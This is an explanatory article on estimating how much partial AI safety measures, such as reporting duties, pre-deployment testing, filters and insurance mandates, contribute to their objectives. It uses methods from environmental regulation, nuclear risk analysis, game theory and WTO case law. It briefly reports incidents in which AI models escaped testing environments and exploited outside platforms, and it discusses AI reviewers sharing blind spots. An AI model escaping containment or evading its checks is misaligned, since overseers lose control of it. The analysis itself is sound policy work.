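# Comparing partial AI safety measures by how much each contributes to its objective

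## What does it mean for a safety measure to contribute to its objective?

AI safety measures are the rules, practices and technical safeguards that governments and companies adopt to reduce risks from artificial intelligence. Some are laws that require developers to disclose what they are building, and others are software, such as a filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a weapon. Hardly any of these measures could fully achieve its objective, even if everyone carried it out well. A partial measure is one that could not, and a government or company choosing among several needs a way to estimate how much each one achieves. Analysts of other hazards, such as air pollution, developed many of the concepts needed for this, and writers on AI policy have adopted some and altered others.

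Reporting duties and pre-deployment testing are two measures that recur in AI policy. A reporting duty requires a developer to tell the government when it trains a model with more than a set amount of computation. Training is the process in which a model learns from data, and its computation is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The amount above which a duty applies is called a compute threshold. In pre-deployment testing, the developer or outsiders examine a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards before release.

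Suppose a report and a pre-release test both exist to prevent catastrophes, such as a very large cyberattack. A report does not change the model, so it can prevent a catastrophe only if an official reads it, sees a problem, has the legal power to act and uses that power in time. A test comes closer to preventing one because a bad result gives the developer a reason to repair the model or hold it back, but only if the testers looked for the right thing and somebody acts on what they found. A pre-release test also cannot stop harm that happens before the test. As part of the background to new proposals from California's governor, Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their testing environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms. The proposals therefore go well beyond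 a pre-release test. They would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and would let the state order an emergency shutdown.

### Measures and their objectives

Any ranking of safety measures has many candidates. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) extracted 831 distinct measures from 13 widely discussed documents by governments, standards bodies and research organisations, and sorted 815 of them into four categories and 23 subcategories.

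| Category | Measures | Share of all | Largest subcategory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational process | 295 | 36% | Testing and auditing (127) |
| Governance and oversight | 248 | 30% | Risk management (125) |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | 21% | Risk disclosure (44) |
| Technical and security | 101 | 12% | Model safety engineering (38) |
| Not classified | 16 | 2% | – |

Pre-deployment testing falls under testing and auditing, which 12 of the 13 documents mention. A duty to report training runs fits best under risk disclosure. Saeri and colleagues point out that the counts don't indicate importance. For example, model alignment, the technical methods that make a system follow human values and intentions, has only nine entries. The labels are also unreliable. "Red teaming" is roughly the practice of attacking a model to find its faults, but who does it and what they do vary between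 documents, so a ranking that gave it a single line would mix several measures together.

Saeri and colleagues define a mitigation as "an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk". This definition is slightly awkward for a ranking because it assumes the success that the ranking is supposed to estimate. It is safer to call something a measure if someone adopts it with the aim of reducing a risk, whether or not it works. The taxonomy does not cover the effectiveness or cost of measures, or how they affect one another.

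A more basic gap is that four of the 13 documents do not connect their measures to any particular risks. These four include the *International AI Safety Report 2025* and SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. A measure's objective is the result that its authors want from it, so a measure without a stated objective has nothing to contribute to.

Objectives come in at least two kinds. A final objective is a result people care about for its own sake, such as fewer deaths or fewer catastrophes. An intermediate objective is a condition that should help bring about that result, such as a government that knows who is training large models. The ranking of two measures can depend on which kind of objective is used. In an invented example, a reporting duty achieves 95% of the objective "the government knows who trains large models", while a testing mandate achieves 30% of it, because officials hear of a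 model only when it is nearly ready for release. Reporting by itself prevents 1% of expected catastrophic harm, and testing prevents 15%. Reporting therefore ranks above testing on the intermediate objective but below it on the final one.

New York's registration requirement for AI developers is a nearly pure example of a measure with an intermediate objective. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes a portal where developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must register by 1 January 2027. If the objective is for the state to know who its large developers are, the portal will probably achieve almost all of it within weeks, since there are few such companies and most are well known. The harm that the register prevents by itself must be close to zero. Its value comes from the duties that depend on it, such as reporting critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and how much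 one measure adds to another is a separate problem.

California's law SB 53, in force since January 2026, was designed to serve an intermediate objective. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, the law aims to generate evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy. Developers design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies have the means to check their claims. Because SB 53 serves the goal of preventing catastrophes only indirectly, it would be a mistake to fault it for not having prevented one. It would also be a mistake to treat the number of disclosures as a measure of safety.

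Evaluators have a practical reason to prefer intermediate objectives because they can observe them. In environmental regulation, for example, the US Environmental Protection Agency, or EPA (2024), notes in its *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses* that a study of an existing rule may measure how emissions changed but lack the data to measure how much health outcomes changed. A large body of medical research connects air pollution to health, but AI safety has no comparable research connecting a filed report or a passed test to an averted catastrophe.

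### The choice of baseline

A measure's contribution is the difference in how far its objective is achieved with and without the measure, all else equal. The difficult part is estimating what would happen without it. This is the baseline, which EPA defines as "the best assessment of the way the world would evolve absent the proposed regulation". EPA's analysts project one future with the rule and one without, allowing technology, prices, behaviour and existing policies to change in both, and compare the two. A before-and-after comparison would count everything else that changed in the meantime as an effect of the rule.

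*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the traditional distinction between inherent risk, the level before any mitigation, and residual risk, the level that remains afterwards. Inherent risk corresponds to a baseline with no measures, which is suitable for assessing what all safeguards achieve together. But this baseline overstates the contribution of any single new measure, because existing measures already provide some of the reduction. A measure's marginal contribution is what it adds to the measures already in place.

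Suppose ten developers each pose 10 units of risk, and testing, with the repairs that follow, halves the risk from any developer that does it. If nobody tests, a testing mandate cuts the total risk from 100 to 50, a contribution of 50. If eight of the ten already test, the total is 60 before the mandate (eight times 5, plus two times 10). The mandate still brings it to 50, but contributes only 10.

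Many large developers have at least published a policy for managing severe risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve such companies, and *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) counted thirteen by October 2025. But having a policy does not mean a company tests its models, and the policies are thin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has written down.

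A mandate contributes more when voluntary testing is weak. If the eight volunteers in the example test loosely and remove only a quarter of their risk, the baseline is 80 and a proper mandate contributes 30. The number of companies with a policy is therefore a poor guide to how much a mandate would add, because the quality of their testing matters at least as much.

The baseline also changes over time. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed a voluntary framework in August 2026 for testing the hacking capabilities of advanced models. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* adds that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026. If they do, a federal requirement to use outside auditors would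 contribute less in 2027 than it would have a year earlier. But companies can withdraw voluntary commitments, and Stelling and colleagues found that some had already weakened between versions without clear justification. A mandate that only writes current practice into law may therefore look redundant when it passes but still contribute a good deal later, if practice would otherwise have weakened.

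Another baseline is the risk that exists with other technologies available. In AI policy, this baseline is usually used to assess marginal risk, which is how much risk a model adds, rather than how much a measure removes. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without large language models, largely from historical rates and past cases, and then calculates what the models add. If people could already carry out an attack with a search engine and a textbook, a model may add little risk, and a safeguard on the model can remove at most that added risk. The method works poorly where AI itself creates the danger, as when a system escapes its developer's control, because there is no earlier rate to start from.

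The workshop paper *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers' policies are inconsistent about which other technologies to count in the baseline. It distinguishes a pre-AI baseline, such as a world with only the technology of 2023, from a post-AI baseline, which includes the most risk-enabling models already available. A post-AI baseline can hide cumulative risk. If each new model adds 5% to the risk from the worst model before it, every increase looks minor, but after ten releases the risk is 63% higher than at the start. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of a similar slippery slope and argues that comparison with every available model is inappropriate, since some widespread models already lack sufficient safeguards.

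Under the post-AI baseline, a company can argue that its own safeguards contribute almost nothing once a rival offers an equally capable model without them. When Williams and colleagues reviewed company policies in October 2025, at least six companies' policies referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors. OpenAI's, for example, allowed it to adjust its safeguards in such a case if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm and if it stayed more protective than the rival. The argument is valid only under narrow conditions. The company has to judge the rival's model and its hidden safeguards correctly, which is hard when developers struggle to assess their own. The risk must also not grow with the number of users, but some risks do. A chatbot that gives bad advice to people in a mental health crisis does more damage with more users, whatever its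 competitors offer. And if every company reasons this way, each may be right that its own safeguard contributes little, even as their combined decisions let the total risk rise.

The right baseline still depends on the purpose. Current practice, projected forward, is the natural choice for a legislator deciding whether to pass a testing mandate. A fixed pre-AI baseline is much safer for judging whether the total risk from AI has become unacceptable, because it does not rise along with that risk.

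### Coverage, compliance and effect

With the objective and the baseline fixed, a simple product gives a first estimate of a measure's contribution:

share of risk removed = coverage × compliance × effect among those who comply

Coverage is the share of the risk that comes from the actors or models the measure applies to. Compliance is the share of that covered risk that comes from actors who follow the measure. Effect is the fraction by which the measure lowers the risk from those actors. Suppose a testing mandate applies to developers who account for 80% of the risk, compliance is 90%, and testing halves the risk from a developer who complies. The mandate then removes 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 36% of the risk, leaving a residual risk of 64%.

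Air-quality planners use almost the same expression. The National Emissions Collaborative, which works with EPA on projections of future emissions, multiplies control efficiency (the reduction a device or process change delivers), rule effectiveness (how far the programme achieves the planned reductions) and rule penetration (the percentage of a source category's emissions that comes from facilities under the rule). It subtracts the product from one to get the fraction of emissions that remains. Engineers can measure how much pollution a filter removes from a chimney's emissions, but the AI version has no such data, and the 0.5 in the example above is a guess.

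Coverage should be measured as a share of the risk, not of companies. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft federal testing duty similar to a framework limited to the largest developers. The framework covers a company only if it trains very large models and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or has a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. The handful of firms that qualify could account for close to 100% of the risk if the danger lies in the most capable models, and far less if it lies in cheaper models that smaller developers release later. The draft also limits how the government could respond to a bad test. It could seek to block a model only by asking a federal judge, and only over a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or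 seriously injure more than 50 people. Such limits lower the effect term even where coverage and compliance are perfect.

Compliance should also be weighted by risk. If nine in ten covered developers comply but the tenth carries 40% of the covered risk, the compliance figure is 0.6 rather than 0.9, and the mandate removes 24% of the risk. Companies that break safety rules may well be riskier than average in other respects, so counting companies probably overstates compliance. Penalties do not guarantee high compliance. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the law covers, although bad publicity may deter companies more than the fine.

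The formula also leaves out any shift of risk between developers. If strict tests push dangerous work toward developers outside the rule, part of the 36% reappears there. The formula also leaves out the baseline, meaning what would have happened without the mandate, unless the analyst builds one in. Suppose that developers who account for three quarters of the covered, compliant risk would have tested equally well anyway. Then 27 of the 36 points belong to the baseline and the mandate contributes 9, a cut of about 12% from the 73 points of risk that would have existed without it.

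Multiplying the estimates also compounds their uncertainty. Suppose coverage is between 0.6 and 0.9, compliance between 0.7 and 0.95, and effect between 0.2 and 0.7, which are plausible ranges for a measure that nobody has tried at scale. The product then ranges from 8% to 60%. With ranges that wide, the ranking of two measures could easily reverse.

### Share, amount and cost

The importance of a percentage change in risk depends on how large the risk was to begin with. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Suppose measure A removes 36% of a risk that has a 0.1% chance of occurring each year, and measure B removes 5% of an equally severe risk that has a 2% chance. A has the larger relative effect, but it lowers the yearly probability by 0.036 percentage points, while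 B lowers it by 0.1, nearly three times as much.

Cost can reverse the order again. If A costs $10 million a year and B costs $100 million, A buys 3.6 times as much reduction per dollar. A government with $100 million and many cheap options like A should start with those. One with ample money but time to pass only one bill should choose B. Ranking by cost-effectiveness alone also favours measures that achieve little but cost almost nothing, so a bare reporting duty could rank first. EPA asks its analysts to compare options by net benefits, total benefits minus total costs, which takes the size of the effect into account. When they cannot quantify every effect, it advises them to start with those most likely to change net benefits and the ranking of the options, and to describe the rest in words, with any evidence of their size.

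## How does one measure change what another contributes?

Most AI safety measures operate alongside others, and each one's contribution depends on which others are in force. The separate effects of two measures therefore rarely add up to their joint effect. In a hypothetical country with neither a reporting duty nor a testing mandate, the risk of an AI catastrophe is 2.0% a year.

| Measures in force | Annual risk | Reduction |
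|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.0% | – |
| Reporting only | 1.8% | 0.2 points |
| Testing only | 1.4% | 0.6 points |
| Both | 0.8% | 1.2 points |

The separate reductions add up to 0.8 percentage points, but the two measures together achieve 1.2. Measures that achieve more together than the sum of their separate effects, as these do, are complements, and measures that achieve less are substitutes. One plausible reason these two are complements is that officials learn from reports which models to test, and test results give them a reason to act on a report.

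The order of adoption now matters. Reporting contributes 0.2 points if the country adopts it first and 0.6 if testing is already in force. Testing contributes 0.6 points if it comes first and 1.0 if it comes second. All four figures are correct, but a total is correct only if both figures are for the same order of adoption. Adding the larger figure for each measure gives 1.6 points, more than the 1.2 the measures achieve together, while adding the smaller figure for each leaves 0.4 points unexplained.

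### Dividing the credit

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint result in 1953. The Shapley value of a measure is its contribution averaged over every possible order of adoption. With two measures there are only two orders, so reporting gets (0.2 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 0.4 points and testing gets (0.6 + 1.0) ÷ 2 = 0.8. These sum to exactly 1.2, as Shapley values always do, because the steps in any single order add up to the total. For n measures the formula is

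φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the reduction in risk that a set of measures S achieves, |S| is the number of measures in it, and the sum runs over every set that leaves out measure i. The analyst needs to know the risk under every combination of measures. Two measures require four figures, but ten require 1,024, far more than anyone could estimate well for AI.

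The Shapley value suits questions about credit. If two agencies run existing measures, and political chance decided which started first, it divides the credit for their combined result fairly. It is the wrong figure for deciding which measures to adopt. Suppose avoiding each 0.1 point of annual risk is worth $10 million a year, reporting costs $50 million a year, and testing costs $65 million.

| Option | Benefit | Cost | Net benefit |
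|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting only | $20 million | $50 million | −$30 million |
| Testing only | $60 million | $65 million | −$5 million |
| Both | $120 million | $115 million | +$5 million |

A regulator who assesses the measures one at a time, each against a baseline of no measures, will reject both. One who uses Shapley values will credit testing with $80 million and reporting with $40 million, adopt testing alone, and lose $5 million a year. Only a comparison of whole packages finds the best option. (Trade tribunals also let governments defend a measure as one part of a package.)

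If testing is already law and will stay, adding a reporting duty would cut the risk by a further 0.6 points. That reduction is worth $60 million and the duty costs $50 million, so the regulator should adopt it. The marginal contribution is the right figure whenever the other measures are settled, including when the decision is whether to repeal a measure. If both measures are in force, scrapping the reporting duty would raise the risk by 0.6 points, whatever its Shapley value.

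### Safeguards that fail together

Safeguards that do the same job are usually substitutes. Suppose two filters each stop 90% of attempts to get dangerous help from a chatbot. If they fail independently, 1% of attempts get through both, so the second filter adds 9 percentage points to the first filter's 90. But if 8% of attempts get through both, the second adds only 2 points. Testing each filter alone would give 90% in both cases, so the overlap has to be measured separately.

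Nuclear engineers use the term common-cause failure for a single event or weakness that disables several safeguards at once. When a tsunami hit the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, it knocked out nearly all the backup diesel generators together, so having many of them was little help. A simple model of the problem uses a beta factor, β, which is the fraction of a safeguard's failures that come from a shared cause. For two safeguards that each fail with probability q,

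probability that both fail ≈ βq + [(1 − β)q]²

With q at 10% and β at 80%, this gives about 8%, as in the example above. With β at 10%, it still gives about 1.8%, nearly double the figure for independent filters. So even a small overlap matters a lot when each safeguard is fairly good.

The same arithmetic applies to methods of training AI systems to behave safely. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares one technique that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten are independent, they all fail together once in ten billion cases. If they are perfectly correlated, they all fail together 10% of the time, ten times as often as the single technique.

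Dung and Mai examined seven alignment techniques and seven ways in which they might fail, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of them. One general problem is that developers may be unwilling to accept the "safety tax", the money or performance they give up to make a system safe. A developer in a hurry might drop several techniques at once for that reason. Other weaknesses are specific to one technique. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and the method fails if falsehoods are easier to argue for than truths. The analysis is theoretical, so it doesn't measure how often the techniques fail together.

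Dung and Mai say researchers should often choose a technique that fails in different conditions from the rest over one that fails less often. For example, suppose the existing filter misses 10 attempts in 100, and a company can add one of two others. Filter A misses only 5 in 100, but the existing filter also misses 4 of those. Filter B misses 20 in 100, independently of the existing filter. Adding A leaves 4 attempts that get through, while adding B leaves 2, so B is the better addition even though it misses four times as many attempts by itself.

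Using AI to check AI could make the overlap larger. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers software that AI models write, defend and test. If all three models have similar training, they may have the same blind spots, and the testing model would then miss the flaws that the writing model tends to introduce. The paper cites evidence from many pairs of models that errors become more correlated as models become more capable. If that holds, a second AI reviewer could add less protection over time even as each reviewer improves.

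Layering measures can still help. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares the layers to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together reduce infection substantially although none is fully effective. Those measures probably combine well largely because they work in quite different ways.

### How nuclear analysts rank safeguards

Nuclear analysts have ranked overlapping safeguards for decades. They build a model of a plant's total risk, change one safeguard at a time and see how far the total moves. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, defined two of the standard figures:

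risk achievement worth = risk if the safeguard always fails ÷ current risk

risk reduction worth = current risk ÷ risk if the safeguard never fails

Risk achievement worth shows which safeguards operators most need to keep working, and risk reduction worth shows which would reduce risk most if improved. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets analysts express either one as a difference instead of a ratio. As a difference, risk achievement worth equals a safeguard's marginal contribution if a failed safeguard does no more harm than an absent one.

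The two figures can rank the same measures in opposite orders. In the hypothetical country, the risk is 0.8% with both measures in force. Suppose that perfect reporting would cut the risk to 0.4%, because officials would hear of every model and could have it tested, but that perfect testing would cut the risk only to 0.7%, because some models would still go unreported.

| Measure | Risk if it always fails | Risk achievement worth | Risk if it never fails | Risk reduction worth |
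|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | 1.4% | 1.75 | 0.4% | 2.00 |
| Testing | 1.8% | 2.25 | 0.7% | 1.14 |

Protecting testing from budget cuts is more important than protecting reporting, but if improving either costs about the same, new money should go to reporting first. A single ranking of the two measures would not show both priorities.

*Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the NRC's chairman, warned that safeguards these figures rate as unimportant individually may be important as a group. Two filters that stop exactly the same 90% of attempts are an extreme case. Removing only one changes nothing, so each has a risk achievement worth of 1.0, the lowest possible score for a safeguard that does no harm. An official who cut every safeguard with a low score would remove both filters, raising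 the share of attempts that get through from 10% to 100%.

The committee also considered the cut-offs for "high" importance somewhat arbitrary. Some plants used a risk achievement worth above 2.0 as part of their test and others used different numbers, none with a known relation to the plant's total risk. In the table, a cut-off of 2.0 alone would include testing but leave out reporting, even though losing reporting would raise the risk by three quarters. The committee preferred to calculate how each decision would change a measure of the plant's total risk, such as the frequency of damage to the reactor core, and to use importance measures where that was too difficult. Either approach requires a decent model of the total risk, because leaving out fires or human error distorts the rankings.

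### Layers against biological misuse

Several layers of protection could stop someone from using AI to help make a biological weapon, and some depend heavily on others. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a June 2025 roundtable of more than 50 experts. They favoured defences in both AI and biology, from safeguards on models to preparations for an outbreak. They considered model safeguards necessary but insufficient, and several considered screening DNA orders especially useful. Companies that make DNA to order can check the sequence and the customer before shipping.

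| Layer | What it does | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Model safeguards | Refuse dangerous requests, filter outputs and monitor use | The developer keeping control of the model |
| Access limits | Keep the most capable models for vetted users | The same, and no equally capable model being freely available |
| Screening of DNA orders | Stops dangerous sequences from becoming physical DNA | Buyers having to use a company that screens, and software that recognises the danger |
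| Detection and response | Limit the damage if prevention fails | Funding, and few enough false alarms for officials to trust the system |

The most important dependency concerns a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what it does. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers and retrain it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) therefore treats access control as the most consequential of the safeguards on models. A single leak or release of the weights defeats several other safeguards at once, because the developer cannot monitor the people who run their own copies, filter the outputs of those copies or cut anyone off from them.

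Removing dangerous material from the training data lasts somewhat better because its effect stays in the weights, but it is still only a partial barrier. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses known to infect humans. Another team then retrained the model on 110 such viruses and recovered a modest part of the missing ability. Many specialised biological tools are also already open, and access limits on other models do little to restrict their use. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of 57 leading tools in which 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source.

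DNA screening does not depend on closed weights, since an attacker needs physical material wherever the design came from. But much of the screening software looks for similarity to known hazards and does not assess what a sequence would do. Chan and colleagues trace several screening failures to this weakness, including difficulty with sequences that AI has redesigned. Developers have updated some screening tools, with substantially better results. A second company that uses the same kind of software shares the weakness, so it would still add less protection than one that uses a different method. Benchtop machines that make DNA in the buyer's laboratory can bypass the companies' checks unless manufacturers build screening into them.

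An invented example shows how these dependencies change each layer's contribution. With closed weights, safeguards and access limits on models stop 60 of 100 attempts. DNA screening stops half of the remaining 40, so it contributes 20 stopped attempts and 20 get through. Then somebody releases the weights of an equally capable model, and these measures on models stop nothing. If screening still stops half of all attempts, 50 get through, and its contribution has risen from 20 to 50 although the screening is no better. But if the open model also helps people get past screening, so that it stops only 30%, then 70 attempts get through, rather than the 50 an analyst would expect by treating the layers as independent.

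The example also has implications for spending. Raising screening from 30% to 50% effectiveness stops 20 more attempts once the weights are open, but only 8 more while the other layers still work. A government that expects capable open models soon should therefore already value better screening above its current marginal contribution. Forecasters have estimated the combined effect of biological safeguards, which avoids adding up separate estimates.

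### Weak rules that backfire

A partial measure can also contribute less than nothing if people respond to it by taking less care. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, analyse one way this could happen. They use game theory, the mathematics of how people act when the result depends on what others do. Their game has a regulator and two firms: a developer that builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Play goes in a fixed order:

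1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The firms agree how to share the revenue.
3. The developer chooses how safe to make the model.
4. The specialist chooses how much safety to add, and the firms sell the product.

Either firm can withdraw, in which case neither earns anything. The simplest version treats safety as a single number. Customers pay more for a safer product, and each further improvement costs more than the last. Both firms obey the rules, want only profit and can predict each other's choices. With the simplest numbers in the paper and an equal share of the revenue,

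each firm's profit = ½ × final safety − (safety that the firm adds)²

Without any rules, each firm adds 0.25 to the product's safety level, since adding more would cost the firm more than it brings in. The product reaches a safety level of 0.50, and each firm earns 0.1875.

Now the regulator requires specialists, and only specialists, to reach a safety level of 0.49. The product already exceeds this minimum, but the developer can now add nothing, knowing that the specialist must bring the product up to 0.49 to sell it. The developer's revenue falls from 0.25 to 0.245, but it saves its entire cost of 0.0625. The specialist's profit drops to about 0.005, which is still slightly better than withdrawing. Safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49. In the paper's version, the firms bargain over the revenue. The developer takes about 88% of it and keeps investing almost as much as before, but the product again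 ends at 0.49.

The loss can be larger. If the firms share the revenue equally, the same formulas imply that any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety to that minimum, a loss of up to a quarter. A minimum below 0.375 has no effect, because the developer earns more by investing as before. Laufer and colleagues prove that a minimum can backfire only if it is below the level the firms would reach without rules. They also prove that, in this simple version of the game, some minimum will backfire however the firms share the revenue, as long as both get some.

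Rules on both firms work much better. If the developer must reach 0.50 and the specialist must bring the product to 1.00, safety doubles and each firm earns 0.25, more than without rules. Both would have preferred this result from the start, but neither could rely on the other to invest enough. Even a weak rule for the developer can help. With equal shares, requiring the developer to reach 0.25 contributes nothing by itself, because it would do so anyway, but adding this requirement to the weak rule for specialists keeps safety at 0.50.

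These results come from a model and use no data on real firms. Laufer and colleagues also solved nearly 50,000 versions of a game in which firms choose both safety and performance, and weak rules aimed mainly at specialists backfired there too, but those simulations rest on similar assumptions. The most doubtful assumption is that a specialist can make up for whatever the developer leaves out. A hospital software company can add a filter to a chatbot, but it can't easily remove dangerous knowledge from a model that someone else trained and controls. The game also omits reasons a developer may have to invest, such as fear of lawsuits or a bad reputation. The model gives regulators a good reason to watch what developers do after a rule for specialists takes effect, but it doesn't provide a number they could use to rank safety measures.

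### Insurance and moral hazard

Requiring AI developers to carry insurance could backfire by another route. Insurance creates moral hazard, which means that a company takes less care because somebody else will pay for the damage. Insurers have reasons to push the other way. They can charge riskier companies more, leave them to pay part of each loss, inspect their practices and refuse cover to those that ignore safety standards. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, treats the effect on safety as the balance of the two:

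contribution of insurance = risk removed by the insurer's loss control − risk added by moral hazard

Suppose a company has a 2.0% chance each year of causing a serious accident, and having insurance makes it less careful, which raises the chance to 2.6%. If the insurer's inspections and conditions then cut the risk by 1.1 points, the risk falls to 1.5%, and insurance has contributed a reduction of 0.5 points. If they cut it by only 0.3 points, the risk is 2.3%, and insurance's contribution is −0.3 points. Counting the hazards that inspectors found and fixed would make insurance look useful in both cases.

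Trout argues that insurance has the most potential where companies have too little reason to be careful. A company with $1 billion in assets that causes $100 billion of damage can pay only 1% of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little incentive to prevent the harm. Insurance can weaken that incentive only slightly, while a premium that reflects the full risk could strengthen it a good deal. Liability and insurance are complements, however, because a company that the law doesn't hold liable has almost nothing to insure against.

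It is much less certain whether insurers would realise that potential. Trout cites critics who have documented insurers charging too little to win customers, or encouraging companies to tick boxes and hide information. He therefore recommends a narrow mandate that covers only catastrophic risks and favours a specialised insurer, possibly one owned jointly by the developers. The mandate would bar a developer from insuring itself through its own subsidiary, because nobody outside the company would then be pressing it to take more care. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and so has an interest in the conclusion, although he also argues that a broad mandate with low limits would be the worse choice.

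## How do courts and trade tribunals judge a measure that only partly works?

Judges have long experience with partial measures, because companies and foreign governments often challenge health and safety rules by arguing that the rules achieve too little to justify their harm to trade. A court decides whether one measure achieves enough to justify its burden, and whether a less burdensome one would have achieved as much. It does not rank a list of measures, as a ministry scoring its options would.

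### The necessity test

The World Trade Organization (WTO) hears complaints by one government about another's trade barriers. In the two WTO cases below, a panel ruled first and the Appellate Body then heard an appeal. WTO rules forbid most import bans, but Article XX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade makes an exception for measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health". To decide whether a measure is necessary, a panel works through four questions:

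1. How important is the interest that the measure protects?
2. How much does the measure contribute to its objective?
3. How much does it restrict trade?
4. Was there a reasonably available alternative that would restrict trade less and contribute as much?

The panel weighs the importance of the objective, how much the measure contributes to it, and how much the measure restricts trade. It forms a preliminary view, then checks that view by comparing the measure with the alternatives. "Necessary" is weaker here than in ordinary speech. The Appellate Body has described a scale from merely "making a contribution to" the objective to being "indispensable", and has placed "necessary" much closer to "indispensable". A partial measure can therefore qualify, but only if it contributes more than a little.

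Governments choose their own level of protection, and a panel cannot tell them to accept more risk. The defending government must show that its measure is necessary, but the complaining government has to propose the alternatives. The defender can then reply that an alternative would leave more risk than it has chosen to accept, or that the alternative is not reasonably available because it exists only in theory, costs far too much or is too technically difficult.

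### Brazil's ban on retreaded tyres

The WTO Appellate Body applied the test to a partial measure in *Brazil – Measures Affecting Imports of Retreaded Tyres* (2007). A retreaded tyre is a used tyre with a new tread, and it wears out sooner than a new tyre. Mosquitoes that carry dengue and malaria breed in discarded tyres, and tyre fires release toxic fumes. Brazil banned imports of retreaded tyres to reduce these risks "to the maximum extent possible". The European Communities, then the EU's name at the WTO, complained. Brazil accepted that the ban broke the general rule and relied on the health exception.

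The panel first considered whether the ban could reduce the number of waste tyres. Without imported retreads, drivers would buy new tyres, which last longer, or retreads made from Brazil's own used tyres, which would otherwise have become waste straight away. The panel checked that Brazil had the capacity to retread tyres, that Brazilian firms were already retreading at least some local ones, and that new tyres sold in Brazil were good enough to retread. It then concluded that fewer waste tyres could reasonably mean less disease and fewer fires.

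The panel never estimated how much the measure would reduce the number of waste tyres. The European Communities argued that it had to, because nobody can weigh a contribution without knowing its size. The Appellate Body disagreed, holding that a measure contributes when there is "a genuine relationship of ends and means" between it and the objective, and that a panel may assess the contribution in numbers or in words, depending on the risk and the available evidence. It conceded that estimates would have been very useful and would have strengthened the panel's findings.

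The Appellate Body was stricter about how much the ban had to achieve. Brazil had argued that, because it wanted the lowest possible risk, even a marginal contribution would make the ban necessary. The judges disagreed and held that the contribution of a measure as restrictive as an import ban had to be "material, not merely marginal or insignificant". A government could prove this with past data, projections, or reasoning from hypotheses tested against evidence. The judges allowed projections because some measures, such as those against climate change, take years to show results, and because it can be hard to separate the effect of one measure from the rest of a package.

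These two positions are hard to reconcile. One study in evidence put the share of car tyres that Brazilians retreaded below 10%, which suggests that the gain from domestic retreading might have been small. The panel discussed the study but gave more weight to other evidence. The Appellate Body then found the contribution material, although nobody had estimated its size. It is hard to see how the judges could have told a material contribution from a marginal one without an estimate. They relied partly on the ban being a "key element" of Brazil's wider strategy on waste tyres.

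That strategy also decided what happened to several of the proposed alternatives.

| Proposed alternative | Why the judges rejected it |
|---|---|
| More domestic retreading, better enforcement of a separate ban on used tyres, better collection schemes | Already part of Brazil's strategy |
| Landfills and stockpiles | Risk of fires, mosquitoes and, in landfills, leaking toxins |
| Incineration | Risk of toxic emissions |
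| Recycling into asphalt and other products | Too expensive to deal with enough tyres |

One existing scheme required manufacturers and importers to dispose of five waste tyres for every four new ones. The Appellate Body treated such measures as complements to the ban and held that replacing one with another would weaken the whole policy. This reasoning makes sense for a scheme that is already fully in effect, but it is less convincing for better enforcement, because an improvement that Brazil had not yet made could in principle have achieved some of what the ban did.

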